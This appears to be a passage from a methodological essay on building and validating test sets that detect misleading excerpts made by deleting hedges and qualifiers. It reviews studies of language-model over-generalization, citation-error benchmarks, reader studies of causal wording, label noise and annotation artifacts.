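- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a treatment

They called a text "generalized" if it had at least one of these and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, independently coded 100 of the texts. Agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95.

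In one set of comparisons, six newer models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts. The table shows how many summaries were generalized when the original abstract was not. The simple prompt asked only for a summary. The step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test every model with every prompt.

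| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |

Changes in the other direction were rare, at 0–7%. Older models generalized less often, although part of the gap comes from a different mix of abstracts. On full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times higher in the model summaries than in summaries specialists wrote for other doctors.

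Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalize, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception. Across the abstract summaries, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the simple prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Belem and colleagues had more success when they told models specifically to preserve the degree of certainty. Naming the property to preserve may help, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

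The headline rates depend heavily on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the types of change for the four older models, and in every condition the number of summaries that became generalized equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This makes sense because generics are in the present tense by definition, but it also means the overall measure misses some changes. With the simple prompt, 51 of GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries introduced a generic, but only 41 counted as newly generalized, presumably because some abstracts already contained a present-tense conclusion.

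Some of the counted changes would mislead few readers. For example, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding that linked bariatric surgery to less cancer, but kept the limit to adults with obesity. A change to a finding about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, was more serious. The abstract reported that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's version described the drug as "effective and safe" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the time limit, and added a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion.

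A test set could include both examples, but it should not automatically give them the same label. Peters and Chin-Yee note that some generics are justified, and they measured departures from the original wording without judging what readers would conclude. The models they tested all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The examples are still useful as templates for the kinds of limits that summaries omit.

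### VeriCite and the problem of naming the error

Researchers also drop limits when they cite each other's work. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriCite, a set of 1,453 citations paired with the text they cite. Each citation is either correct or has one of nine types of error.

People wrote the distortions by hand. For one part of the set, annotators took questions and answers about language-processing papers, turned each answer into a correct citation, and then distorted it to introduce a chosen type of error. They could rephrase the result to make it fluent, and they explained the error in writing. For the other part, researchers classified distorted citations from an earlier collection.

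Liu and colleagues then asked eight language models to choose among the ten labels. The table shows the range of F1 scores when the models reasoned before answering.

| Label | What the citation does | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the source | 504 | 78–86 |
| No evidence | Makes a claim that the source never addresses | 431 | 92–99 |
| Entity error | Changes a name or other specific detail | 116 | 39–55 |
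| Opposite | Reverses the finding | 92 | 62–75 |
| Numeric error | Changes a number | 85 | 73–87 |
| Over-generalization | Broadens a specific finding | 74 | 28–53 |
| Over-specific | Narrows a general finding | 61 | 17–52 |
| Tortured phrase | Replaces a technical term with a strange one | 47 | 26–82 |
| Partial evidence | Adds something the source doesn't cover | 25 | 19–43 |
| Other | Fits none of the above | 18 | 0–6 |

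The models were much better at recognising a reversed finding than a broadened one. Reasoning helped some of them considerably, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on over-generalization from 3 to 39, but Claude-Sonnet-5.5 scored slightly lower with it.

A low score here doesn't necessarily mean that a model labeled the citation as correct, because it may have chosen the wrong error label. Liu and colleagues tried to separate these cases by merging all nine errors into one category, and report average F1 scores of 92–97 for telling correct citations from incorrect ones. Those averages and the scores in the table can't both be right. Merging the errors leaves the F1 for "correct" unchanged, so a model that scored 86 on that label could average at most 93, even with a perfect score on the errors. The published average for that model is 96.4. The scores in the table agree with the overall ten-label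 results, so the merged figures are probably wrong. It remains unclear how often the models label an over-generalization as any kind of error.

The labels are also hard to distinguish. Liu and colleagues define over-generalization as expanding a specific finding into a broader claim, such as when a citation extends a finding about Twitter to all social media. An over-specific citation narrows a broad finding into a more specific claim. In a partly supported citation, the source supports one part of the claim but gives no way to judge the rest. One real example cites a paper on body weight, heart disease and stroke as evidence about cancer too.

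Suppose a passage reports that a drug reduced falls in adults over 65, and an excerpt without the age limit supports the claim that the drug works at any age. This looks like over-generalization, but it also fits the definition of partial evidence, because the passage supports the claim for older adults and gives no information about younger ones. The Twitter example has the same ambiguity. Annotators probably use "partial evidence" when a claim lists several things and the source covers only some of them, but the definition doesn't require a list.

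Deleting items from a list can also make a citation over-specific, so that the study looks narrower than it was. One of VeriCite's distorted citations leaves out several of the variables that a study used, including age and income. Deleting a limit on a study's participants has the opposite effect and makes the study look broader.

Two schemes can classify the same mistake differently, as another real example shows. A paper counted how many focus groups other studies had used, and a later paper cited it as recommending a particular number. Liu and colleagues call this over-specific, but under Peters and Chin-Yee's scheme, turning a description into a recommendation makes a finding more general.

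Annotators agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.76 on 15 citations from the earlier collection and 0.63 on 49 of the newly distorted ones. A machine-learning expert then checked the labels on which the annotators had agreed, and confirmed 83% of them in the first sample and all of them in the second. The samples covered every type of error, so each can have included only a few over-generalizations, too few to show whether people can reliably distinguish over-generalization from similar types of error.

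A deletion-based test set avoids much of this difficulty if it records which words the editor removed. Two careful people may disagree about whether an item is an "over-generalization", but they can check the record to see whether the age limit was deleted. VeriCite's nine types also don't include a separate one for a lost hedge, which annotators might put under over-generalization or "other". People would still have to judge whether the passage supports the claim, but that is simpler than choosing among ten labels.

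## Does the deletion change what a reader concludes?

A program can record that it deleted "may" from a sentence, but the record doesn't show whether the resulting excerpt is misleading. The label is justified only if four things are true:

1. The deleted words limited what the author asserted.
2. The sentence has a different literal meaning without them.
3. Readers notice the difference, so people who see the excerpt draw a different conclusion from people who see the passage.
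4. The difference matters to the claim, so that the excerpt supports it and the passage does not.

Words that usually limit an assertion sometimes don't. *Recognizing speculative language in biomedical research articles* contrasts two uses of "indicates that". In one, an empty cell in a table indicates that the researchers did not use a particular query, which explains how to read the table. In the other, the lack of one protein in certain cells indicates that signalling requires a different protein, which is an interpretation and could be wrong. Rewriting both as flat statements would overstate only the second.

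A deletion can also leave the literal meaning unchanged. "Side effects can sometimes occur" means much the same without "sometimes", because "can" already implies that they don't always occur. When the literal meaning does change, readers may not notice, as with the window advertisement that promised savings of "up to 47%". Readers may also notice a change that has nothing to do with the claim, as in the earlier examples of harmless deletions.

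### How often a deletion removes something the claim needs

The best evidence comes from SufficientFacts, a test set that Atanasova and colleagues built with the parser rules described earlier. They took claims and their Wikipedia evidence from three fact-checking collections, FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, and removed either a whole sentence of evidence or one optional part of a sentence, such as a clause, an adverb, a number or part of a date. People then judged whether the remaining text was enough to reach the original verdict.

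In Atanasova and colleagues' study, the deletions that matter make the evidence insufficient rather than misleading. They tried to avoid deletions that would turn supporting evidence into refuting evidence, so we can learn little about lost negations from their results. But their annotators had to decide whether missing words mattered to a particular claim, as anyone labelling misleading excerpts must.

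One of their examples shows that the type of deletion doesn't determine whether a reader's conclusion changes. The claim is that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001, and the evidence gives the date as 1 October 2011. Deleting the year from the evidence removes the only fact that refutes the claim, while deleting "1 October", another part of the same date, would leave the refutation intact.

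To choose items, Atanasova and colleagues trained three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) to check claims and kept only the cases that all three classified correctly with the full evidence. They ran the models again after the deletion and sorted the cases into three groups: all three models labelled the evidence sufficient, all three labelled it insufficient, or the models disagreed. They took 200 within-sentence deletions per group from each of the three collections, for a total of 1,800. They also took 200 whole-sentence deletions per group from each of FEVER and HoVer, which added 1,200.

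The annotators were online workers who had passed a nine-item qualification test. Three of them judged whether the remaining evidence was sufficient, and the majority decided the label. If they considered it sufficient, they also had to say whether the deleted text was irrelevant to the claim or repeated elsewhere. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.81, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the original verdicts in FEVER and HoVer. People evidently agree much more easily on whether a claim needs some missing words than on how certain a sentence sounds.

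The table shows the results for the within-sentence deletions.

| The three models' view after the deletion | Deletions | Removed needed information, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All considered the evidence sufficient | 600 | 155 (26%) |
| They disagreed | 600 | 494 (82%) |
| All considered the evidence insufficient | 600 | 599 (99.8%) |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,248 (69%) |

The other 552 deletions were harmless. In 536 of them the deleted text was irrelevant to the claim, and in 16 the remaining evidence repeated it. Repetition was more common when whole sentences were deleted, accounting for 67 of 223 harmless deletions. These texts were short, though, and a longer passage has more room to repeat a qualifier.

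The share of all such deletions that remove something important could be well above or below 69%, because the three groups are equal in size only by design. Suppose that, across every possible deletion, all three models classified the evidence as sufficient in 70% of cases, disagreed in 20% and classified it as insufficient in 10%. The overall rate would be about 45%. With the 70% and 10% swapped, it would be 89%. Atanasova and colleagues do not report the real proportions, and the rate for deleted hedges or conditions could be different again. The figure still shows that a test-set maker can't assume that nearly every deletion matters.

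The models did worst when an adverb was missing, recognising only 21% of the time that the evidence had become insufficient. Subordinate clauses were the next hardest, and dates were the easiest, at 63%. This is discouraging for detecting misleading excerpts, because "probably" is an adverb and an if-clause is a subordinate clause. But the models date from 2018 to 2019, and their predictions determined which items were in the sample, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

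### What readers make of causal wording

SufficientFacts tested whether deleted words mattered to a claim, using annotators who were looking for a gap. Ordinary readers might not notice the difference. The most thorough research on this is about the wording scientists use for causes and correlations.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) rated statements on a seven-point scale. The two lowest levels were for texts that made no statement about a relationship or denied one. The table shows the other five levels, with the paper's examples. The last column shows how readers grouped the same kinds of wording in a later study by some of the same researchers.

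| Example | Level on the scale | Readers' grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates | Correlational | Moderate cause |
| Drinking wine linked to cancer risk | Ambiguous | Moderate cause |
| Drinking wine might increase cancer risk | Conditional causal | Moderate cause |
| Drinking wine can increase cancer risk | Can cause | Can cause |
| Drinking wine increases cancer risk | Unconditionally causal | Direct cause |

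Sumner and colleagues counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if its main statement ranked higher on this scale than the strongest statement in the scientific paper. By this measure, 33% of press releases and 39% of news stories about correlational research were exaggerated.

In the four experiments of a later study, *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017), participants rated or ranked headlines by how strongly one thing caused another. They consistently distinguished "makes" from "can make", and "can make" from all weaker phrases, but they did not consistently distinguish "might cause", "linked" and "associated with" from each other.

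*How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) describes a test in which 71 people rated headlines for causality. They gave headlines such as "Being breastfed makes children behave better" at least 75 out of 100, and versions with "is linked to" or "is associated with" around 50. Their level of science education made no difference. In further experiments, readers treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and rated them no higher than "associated with".

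These results support treating some deletions as misleading. Deleting "might" from "might make children behave better" moves the headline from the weakest group to the strongest. Deleting "can" is a smaller change, but readers still notice it. Rewriting "is associated with" as "might increase" goes up two levels on the scale, but it doesn't consistently make readers more likely to see a cause. A program that labelled items by the scale would still call that rewrite misleading.

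How much exaggeration researchers find depends on how they define it. In a replication of the 2014 study, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) distinguish a definition based on "linguistic logic" from one based on what readers understand. They note that exaggeration rates fell when Adams and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 data without counting changes among the three weakest levels. According to Fradera, only about a fifth of the articles then counted as exaggerated.

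Fradera's article also omits a condition. Fradera writes that 81% of news articles exaggerated the causal claims in correlational studies, but Sumner and colleagues found that rate only among news stories *whose press releases had already exaggerated*. The rate for all the stories was 39%. Any reader would get a different impression of the news media, so a deletion like this meets all four requirements.

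The opposite problem arises when readers of the original passage already draw the unjustified conclusion. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, gave people sentences about invented terms, such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben", and asked which of the two caused the other. 77% said the second thing caused the first, whereas the answers should have split evenly if "associated with" suggested no cause. When the sentence said that one thing was associated with a higher or lower risk or probability of the other, 82–94% said the first caused the second.

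Participants in those experiments had to choose a cause, but a third experiment also let participants answer that some other factor explained both. Even then, 47% chose a causal answer for plain "associated with", and most people still said that the first thing caused the second when the sentence was about risk or probability. Gershman and Ullman acknowledge that some participants may have confused causing something with predicting it. Participants also had no background knowledge about the invented words, whereas readers of a real headline about wine might think of other explanations.

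This creates the same difficulty as the window advertisement. Suppose a passage says a drug "is associated with a lower risk of falls" and the excerpt says it "lowers the risk of falls". Most readers may infer a cause from both, although the passage doesn't justify that inference. In ratings that Adams and colleagues collected, readers saw some causality in "associated with" but noticeably less than in "makes". Asking how strongly a text supports a claim might therefore reveal a difference that a yes-or-no question would miss.

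### Labelling by rule, by model or by readers

The easiest way to label items is with a rule that marks an item as misleading if the editor deleted a listed qualifier. Anyone can reproduce the labels, but the rule checks at most that a qualifier is missing and, with some logic, that the literal meaning changed.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured how often a related kind of label is wrong. They paired scientific claims with text that a rule had selected as being on the same subject but not settling the claim. Some of this text came from sentences in a cited paper that earlier annotators had not marked as evidence. When two people checked 250 of these pairs, 10.8% were invalid, for instance because the text did support the claim. In a second batch of 122, where the claim or source document stayed fixed, 3.3% were invalid. They recommend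 treating rule-made items as candidates and reporting results separately for those that people have confirmed.

Rules can also incorporate what researchers know about readers. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) classified the claims in 2,257 news items. Following earlier reader experiments, they counted "may", "might", "linked" and "associated" as equally cautious. They grouped "can increase" with "increases" as strong claims. This avoids labelling a swap between "linked" and "might" as an exaggeration, but it also ignores the loss of "can", which readers in the earlier experiments noticed. A deletion-based test set could separate "can increase" from "increases" and so keep all three groups that readers distinguished.

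An entailment model judges whether one text supports another. It can take the claim into account by checking it against both the excerpt and the original, as a context-comparing detector does, but its judgments may change from run to run. In an example from *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a language model had to decide whether a text gave enough information to tell how much the band Metallica earned from a 2004 tour. It answered on one run that the text gave only the band's total earnings, and on another that the text explicitly gave the tour's earnings.

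*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at detecting omissions, and that the task was harder when there were fewer omissions. It became much easier when a placeholder marked where text had been removed. Poor detection is a problem for using language models to label items with a single unmarked deletion, although newer models may do better. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that large models tend to answer rather than decline when the evidence is insufficient.

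Models used in place of human readers may also rate claims as more credible than people do. Peters and colleagues found that, on a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated the credibility of generic scientific statements about one point higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.7 points higher. A model that overrates credibility could accept a claim from the passage alone, and so label a misleading excerpt harmless.

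SufficientFacts suggests a more limited role for models. When all three models agreed that the evidence had become insufficient, annotators confirmed it in 599 of 600 cases, but the models were wrong about a quarter of the time when they agreed that it was still sufficient. A test-set maker could therefore have people check only the cases that the models don't unanimously flag as insufficient. Discarding those cases to save more money would be a mistake, because the remaining items would be the ones that models already get right.

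The most direct method is to ask readers. If the same person sees the passage and the excerpt side by side, a few judgments per item may be enough. Belem and colleagues collected their human comparisons of certainty this way. But seeing both texts draws attention to a difference that someone who saw only the excerpt could not notice and someone who saw only the passage might skim over.

The alternative is to show each text to different people. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) provide a good model in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*. They rewrote 30 news stories that exaggerated the benefits of a treatment, removing the exaggeration. They randomly assigned each of 900 members of an online patient community to read one version of one story, without telling them the purpose of the study. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment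 was to help patients.

| Type of research in the story | With exaggeration | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Early trial without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

When rewriting the stories, the researchers changed every headline, added cautions and sometimes removed interviews, so deleting one "may" would probably have a much smaller effect. Fifteen people read each version of a story, which is plenty for the averages in the table. For a single story, however, the margin of error would be roughly ±1.8 points, about as large as the effect itself. A test set needs more readers per item because every item needs a label.

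To label an item this way, let p(E) be the share of excerpt readers who say that the text supports the claim, and p(P) the share of passage readers who say so. A reasonable rule is to label the item misleading if

p(E) > 0.5 > p(P)

and the gap is too large to be chance. Suppose that the true shares are 70% and 40%. Detecting that gap reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) takes about 40 readers for each text, or 80,000 judgments for 1,000 items. Three annotators per item would need only 3,000. At the ten cents per judgment that Atanasova and colleagues paid, this is the difference between $8,000 and $300, and long passages would cost more.

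A sensible compromise is to have three trained annotators label every item and to run the larger experiment on a random sample of perhaps 100. If the two methods often disagree, the annotators are probably noticing things ordinary readers miss, or rejecting inferences ordinary readers make.

The result may also depend on how the question is worded. Peters and colleagues found that readers saw past-tense statements as narrower than generic ones and slightly more credible. An experiment that asked only "Do you believe this?" could therefore miss the effect of removing a past tense or get its direction wrong. It is safer to ask whether the text supports the specific claim.

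The effect also depends on who the readers are. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* describes an earlier experiment in which cancer researchers read abstracts with or without exaggeration. They rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial when the abstract contained exaggeration, a smaller effect than among the patients. Expertise may not be the only reason, because abstracts also give more detail than news stories. Still, a test set for a tool that patients will use should not rely entirely on labels from doctors.

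### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

Wrong labels add noise to the scores, and they can also raise the score of a detector that ignores the meaning of the text. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 unedited excerpts, correctly labelled "not misleading", and 1,000 excerpts with deleted qualifiers, all labelled "misleading", but only 700 of the deletions change what a reader should conclude about the claim.

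A *cue-difference detector* flags any excerpt that is missing a cue from the passage, whether or not the loss matters. It flags all 1,000 edited excerpts and none of the others. A perfect detector flags only the 700 that really are misleading. Recall is the share of "misleading" items that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| | Perfect detector | Cue-difference detector |
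|---|---|---|
| Recall, original labels | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy, original labels | 85% | 100% |
| Recall, corrected labels | 100% | 100% |
| Precision, corrected labels | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy, corrected labels | 100% | 85% |

With the original labels, the crude detector looks perfect and the perfect one seems to miss nearly a third of the misleading excerpts. More generally, let v be the share of "misleading" labels that are valid. If a detector flags a share t of the truly misleading excerpts and a share f of the harmless deletions, its measured recall is

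v·t + (1 − v)·f.

If 70% of the excerpts labeled misleading really are misleading (v = 0.7), a detector that flags 80% of both the misleading and the harmless excerpts scores 80%. An improved version that flags 95% of the misleading excerpts and only 10% of the harmless ones scores 69.5%, so a developer who trusted the test set would reject the better version.

Real benchmarks have milder versions of this problem. When *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected the labels in a collection of fact-checking items and removed the ambiguous ones, four of the ten systems tested changed places in the ranking. Those four already had similar scores, so small corrections were enough to reorder them.

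Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong labels in seven benchmarks. The most common source of wrong labels was assigning them mechanically, based on how the item was made, including cases where the benchmark's makers had deliberately inserted an error. One model that scores other models' answers agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

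Their method could help to check a deletion-based test set after several detectors have taken it. It models the probability that a detector agrees with an item's label as

P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the detector's overall ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the probability changes with ability. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so P moves from c for very weak detectors to d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve twice for each item, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger detectors are less likely to match the label, which suggests the label is wrong.

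GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabeled, basing its verdicts on the opinions of several strong models. This check is not fully independent, because the items were considered suspicious when strong models disagreed with their labels. Applied to deleted qualifiers, the method would flag correct labels as errors if the strongest models all read generic statements too broadly.

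People should therefore check a random sample as well. If they examine 200 of the items labelled "misleading" and find that 70% are valid, the true share is probably within about six percentage points of that. A detector whose recall is clearly above 70% must then be flagging some harmless deletions. The harmless deletions are worth relabelling and keeping, because in the example they are the only items on which the perfect detector and the cue-difference detector disagree.

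## How a detector can pass without reading the source

Even if every label in a test set is correct, a detector could score well without checking whether the passage supports the claim. It could learn to recognize edited text from the excerpt alone. Like the cue-difference detector, it could also flag every excerpt that has lost a cue. These shortcuts need separate tests because a test-set maker can easily remove one and leave the other.

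### Traces in the excerpt

A *lexical trace* is a surface feature, left by the editing, that predicts the label. The table shows some traces that deletion can leave.

| Trace | Passage | Edited excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Stranded "did" | Most trials did not find fewer fractures | Most trials did find fewer fractures |
| "Any" without a negation | The trial did not find any benefit | The trial found any benefit |
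| Wrong verb form | The drug may reduce falls | The drug reduce falls |
| Orphaned "but" | The drug may reduce falls, but most trials did not find fewer fractures | The drug may reduce falls, but most trials found fewer fractures |
| Extra space | The drug probably reduces falls | The drug reduces falls, with two spaces after "drug" |
| Missing hedge | The drug possibly reduces falls | The drug reduces falls |

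Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that bad grammar alone can reveal a label. In one collection they studied, a program had replaced a word in each sentence, and bad replacements produced sentences like "That is the way the system creations". A classifier that saw only the altered sentence had to decide whether the original entailed it. It was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for always giving the more common answer. Among the sentences it labelled correctly, 20% of 50 "not entailed" sentences were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 "entailed" ones.

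Careful editing can fix the grammar, but deletion also makes the excerpt shorter. Suppose the lengths of unedited excerpts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six words. If each misleading excerpt has lost one word, a detector that guesses from length alone will be right about 53% of the time. If each has lost four words, such as "in adults over 65", it will be right about 63% of the time.

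The missing hedge is a bigger problem, because no repair can remove it without undoing the deletion. Suppose that 60% of the unedited excerpts in a test set contain a hedge and 10% of the edited ones do. A detector follows the rule "no hedge means misleading". It correctly flags 90% of the edited excerpts and correctly passes 60% of the unedited ones, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the two) is 75%. In general, if a share u of the unedited excerpts and a share e of the edited ones contain a hedge, the rule's balanced accuracy is

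½ + (u − e)/2.

A test set made only by deleting hedges would be worse. Every source sentence would contain a hedge, so u would be 100%. If each sentence had only one hedge, deleting it would make e zero, and the rule would score 100%.

### What classifiers learned from half of each item

The best-known examples of this problem come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. Researchers built a large collection called SNLI by showing online workers photo captions and asking them to write, for each caption, one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34%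 for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a collection with more varied sources, it scored 52–54%.

Negation words were among the strongest clues, because workers who needed a false sentence often wrote one with "nobody", "no" or "never". Sentence length was another, because sentences that might be true tended to be long. Workers also seem to have written some of the true sentences by deleting words from the caption. In 8.8% of the true sentences, every word appeared in the caption, compared with only 0.2% of the others.

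Full inference systems seemed to depend on the same clues. The best of three systems scored 86.5% on SNLI overall but 72.7% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

In a test set made by deleting negations, the misleading excerpts are the ones without "not", whereas in inference data "not" often signals a contradiction. A detector adapted from an inference model might therefore start by treating "not" as a sign of a misleading excerpt, then learn the opposite from the new training data. It can apply either rule without reading the source passage.

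Poliak and colleagues tested ten inference collections with a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair. On six, it clearly beat the baseline of always choosing the most common label. The collection most like a deletion-based test set was among the other four. Pavlick and Callison-Burch built it by inserting or removing an adjective, then asking people whether the first sentence entailed the second. The classifier scored 85.3% on it, the same as the baseline. This is mildly encouraging, since the labels came from people's judgments rather than from the type of edit. But the collection has only about 5,000 pairs, and its labels are so uneven that a weak cue in the hypothesis would have done little to raise the classifier's score.

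Fact-checking collections have a similar problem. FEVER's annotators altered true claims to produce false ones. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) reports that a classifier shown only the claims scored 57.3%, compared with 33.3% for always choosing the most common label. The phrases that best predicted "refuted" were mostly strong negations, which the annotators had introduced when altering the claims. To test whether the classifier was using knowledge of the world to identify false claims, the researchers replaced its pretrained word representations, which carry some of that knowledge, with random ones, and the classifier still scored 54.1%.

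In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a newer classifier scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence. The evidence helped, but by less than the 88.9% alone would suggest. Unaltered claims can be harder to label without evidence. *AmbiFC* (2021) took its claims from real questions, and a claim-only classifier scored 62.2%, barely above the 60.5% for always choosing the most common label.

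Labels are easier to guess from sentences written by language models than from those written by online workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions as the SNLI workers. Classifiers given only the hypothesis, without the caption, scored 86–96% on the models' sentences and 72% on the workers'. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a caption about some other activity. For each of the three models, a simple classifier using just ten words exceeded 60%.

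The word patterns in Mistral's sentences are the most relevant to deleted qualifiers. Of its sentences containing "may" or "could", 98% had the label "might be true", and 94% of those containing "not" had the label "definitely false". A detector could learn to predict many of these labels from the words alone, regardless of what they modified.

These models are old, and a model that only deletes "may" has fewer chances to leave traces of its style than one that writes a whole sentence. The risk is greater when a model also smooths the grammar or writes the claims. Different writers can also leave similar traces. A classifier trained on the SNLI workers' sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's, better than on the workers' own. Using a different model for the test data therefore does not guarantee that a detector's shortcut will stop working.

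### Comparing the words without comparing the meaning

For a cue-difference detector, let K(P) be the set of cues in the part of the passage that the excerpt came from, and K(E) the set of cues in the excerpt. The detector flags the excerpt if

K(P) \ K(E) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one cue in the passage is missing from the excerpt. If the passage is "the drug may reduce falls if taken daily" and the excerpt is "the drug may reduce falls", the missing cue is "if". The detector ignores the claim, so it flags this excerpt even when the deletion is harmless.

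A detector that flags every lost cue will pass a test in which every lost cue makes an excerpt misleading. It doesn't rely on strange grammar or unusual word frequencies, so a classifier given only the excerpts could score 50% on the same test and give the test's maker false confidence in it.

Rewording also defeats a detector that counts cue words. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) reports a pilot study that used such a count to check whether doubts survived when a language model compressed its notes. The model often kept the doubt but changed the words, for example from "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation", and the count recorded this as a loss. A test set made purely by deletion can't reveal this weakness. Kwon's FACTWASH, a tool that checks what AI systems store in memory, relies partly on the same kind of comparison.

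If every faithful excerpt in a test set is an exact quotation and every misleading one has words missing from the middle, simple string matching would score 100%, even without a list of cues.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that a simple text-similarity baseline, TxtEmb, did almost as well on HaluEval, a collection of model-written errors, as Chen and colleagues' classifier, which scored 99.6%. TxtEmb represents each answer by its words, weighting rare words more heavily, and calculates how similar the invented answer is to the reference answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad answer above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

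Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Most of the methods examine a language model's internal activity for signs of error. In four of the datasets, the researchers gave the model ready-made correct and false answers. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model had answered freely and someone judged the answers afterwards.

| Collection | Answers | AUROC of text similarity |
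|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Ready-made | 0.98 |
| Legal questions | Ready-made | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | Ready-made | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Ready-made | 0.69 |
| HaluBench | Freely generated | 0.77 |
| RAGTruth | Freely generated | No result |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that text similarity performs at chance, about 0.50, on freely generated answers. That conflicts with their result of 0.77 for HaluBench, which is higher than for two of the ready-made collections. Their formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, so it is hard to see how it ranks individual answers. The contrast between the two kinds of collection is therefore less clear than they suggest.

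In another, more convincing experiment, their own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when a model answered the same questions freely. Most of its apparent skill depended on how HaluEval presented the answers.

### Measuring the traces

The most direct way to test whether a detector can pass without the source is to train a classifier on the excerpts and their labels, without the passages or claims, and try it on new excerpts. If half the items are misleading, accuracy clearly above 50% means that the excerpts contain clues to their labels. A score near 50% is weaker evidence that they don't, because a better classifier might find clues that this one missed.

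The claims and passages need the same test. If every misleading item has a bold claim and every faithful item has a cautious one, a detector can tell them apart from the claim alone. If a language model created the passages by adding hedges to plain sentences, the passages may contain a similar clue.

Giving the classifier both the excerpt and the claim is a stricter test, but it needs a baseline higher than 50%. Suppose that half the items are misleading, a quarter have faithful excerpts that support their claims, and a quarter have excerpts that don't support their claims. A classifier that flags every excerpt that supports its claim will catch all the misleading items and wrongly flag half the others, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. It can reach that score by reading the excerpt and claim correctly, without using any traces left by the deletions. Only a score above 75% would suggest that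 it uses such traces.

To find out which words cause the problem, one can test each word's association with a label. For a word that appears in n excerpts, let p̂ be the share of those excerpts labelled "misleading", and p₀ the share in the whole test set. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Suppose the earlier example has 1,000 edited and 1,000 unedited excerpts. A hedge appears in 100 of the edited ones and 600 of the unedited ones, so p̂ is 100/700, or 14%, and z is −18.9. If a rare hedge appeared in only seven excerpts, one of them edited, p̂ would be the same but z would be −1.9, which could easily be due to chance.

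*Competency Problems* (2021) uses this statistic on SNLI because the usual alternative, pointwise mutual information, ignores how often a word appears and would rank those two cases equally. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of p̂/p₀. With the new statistic, many more of SNLI's words were found to be associated with a label.

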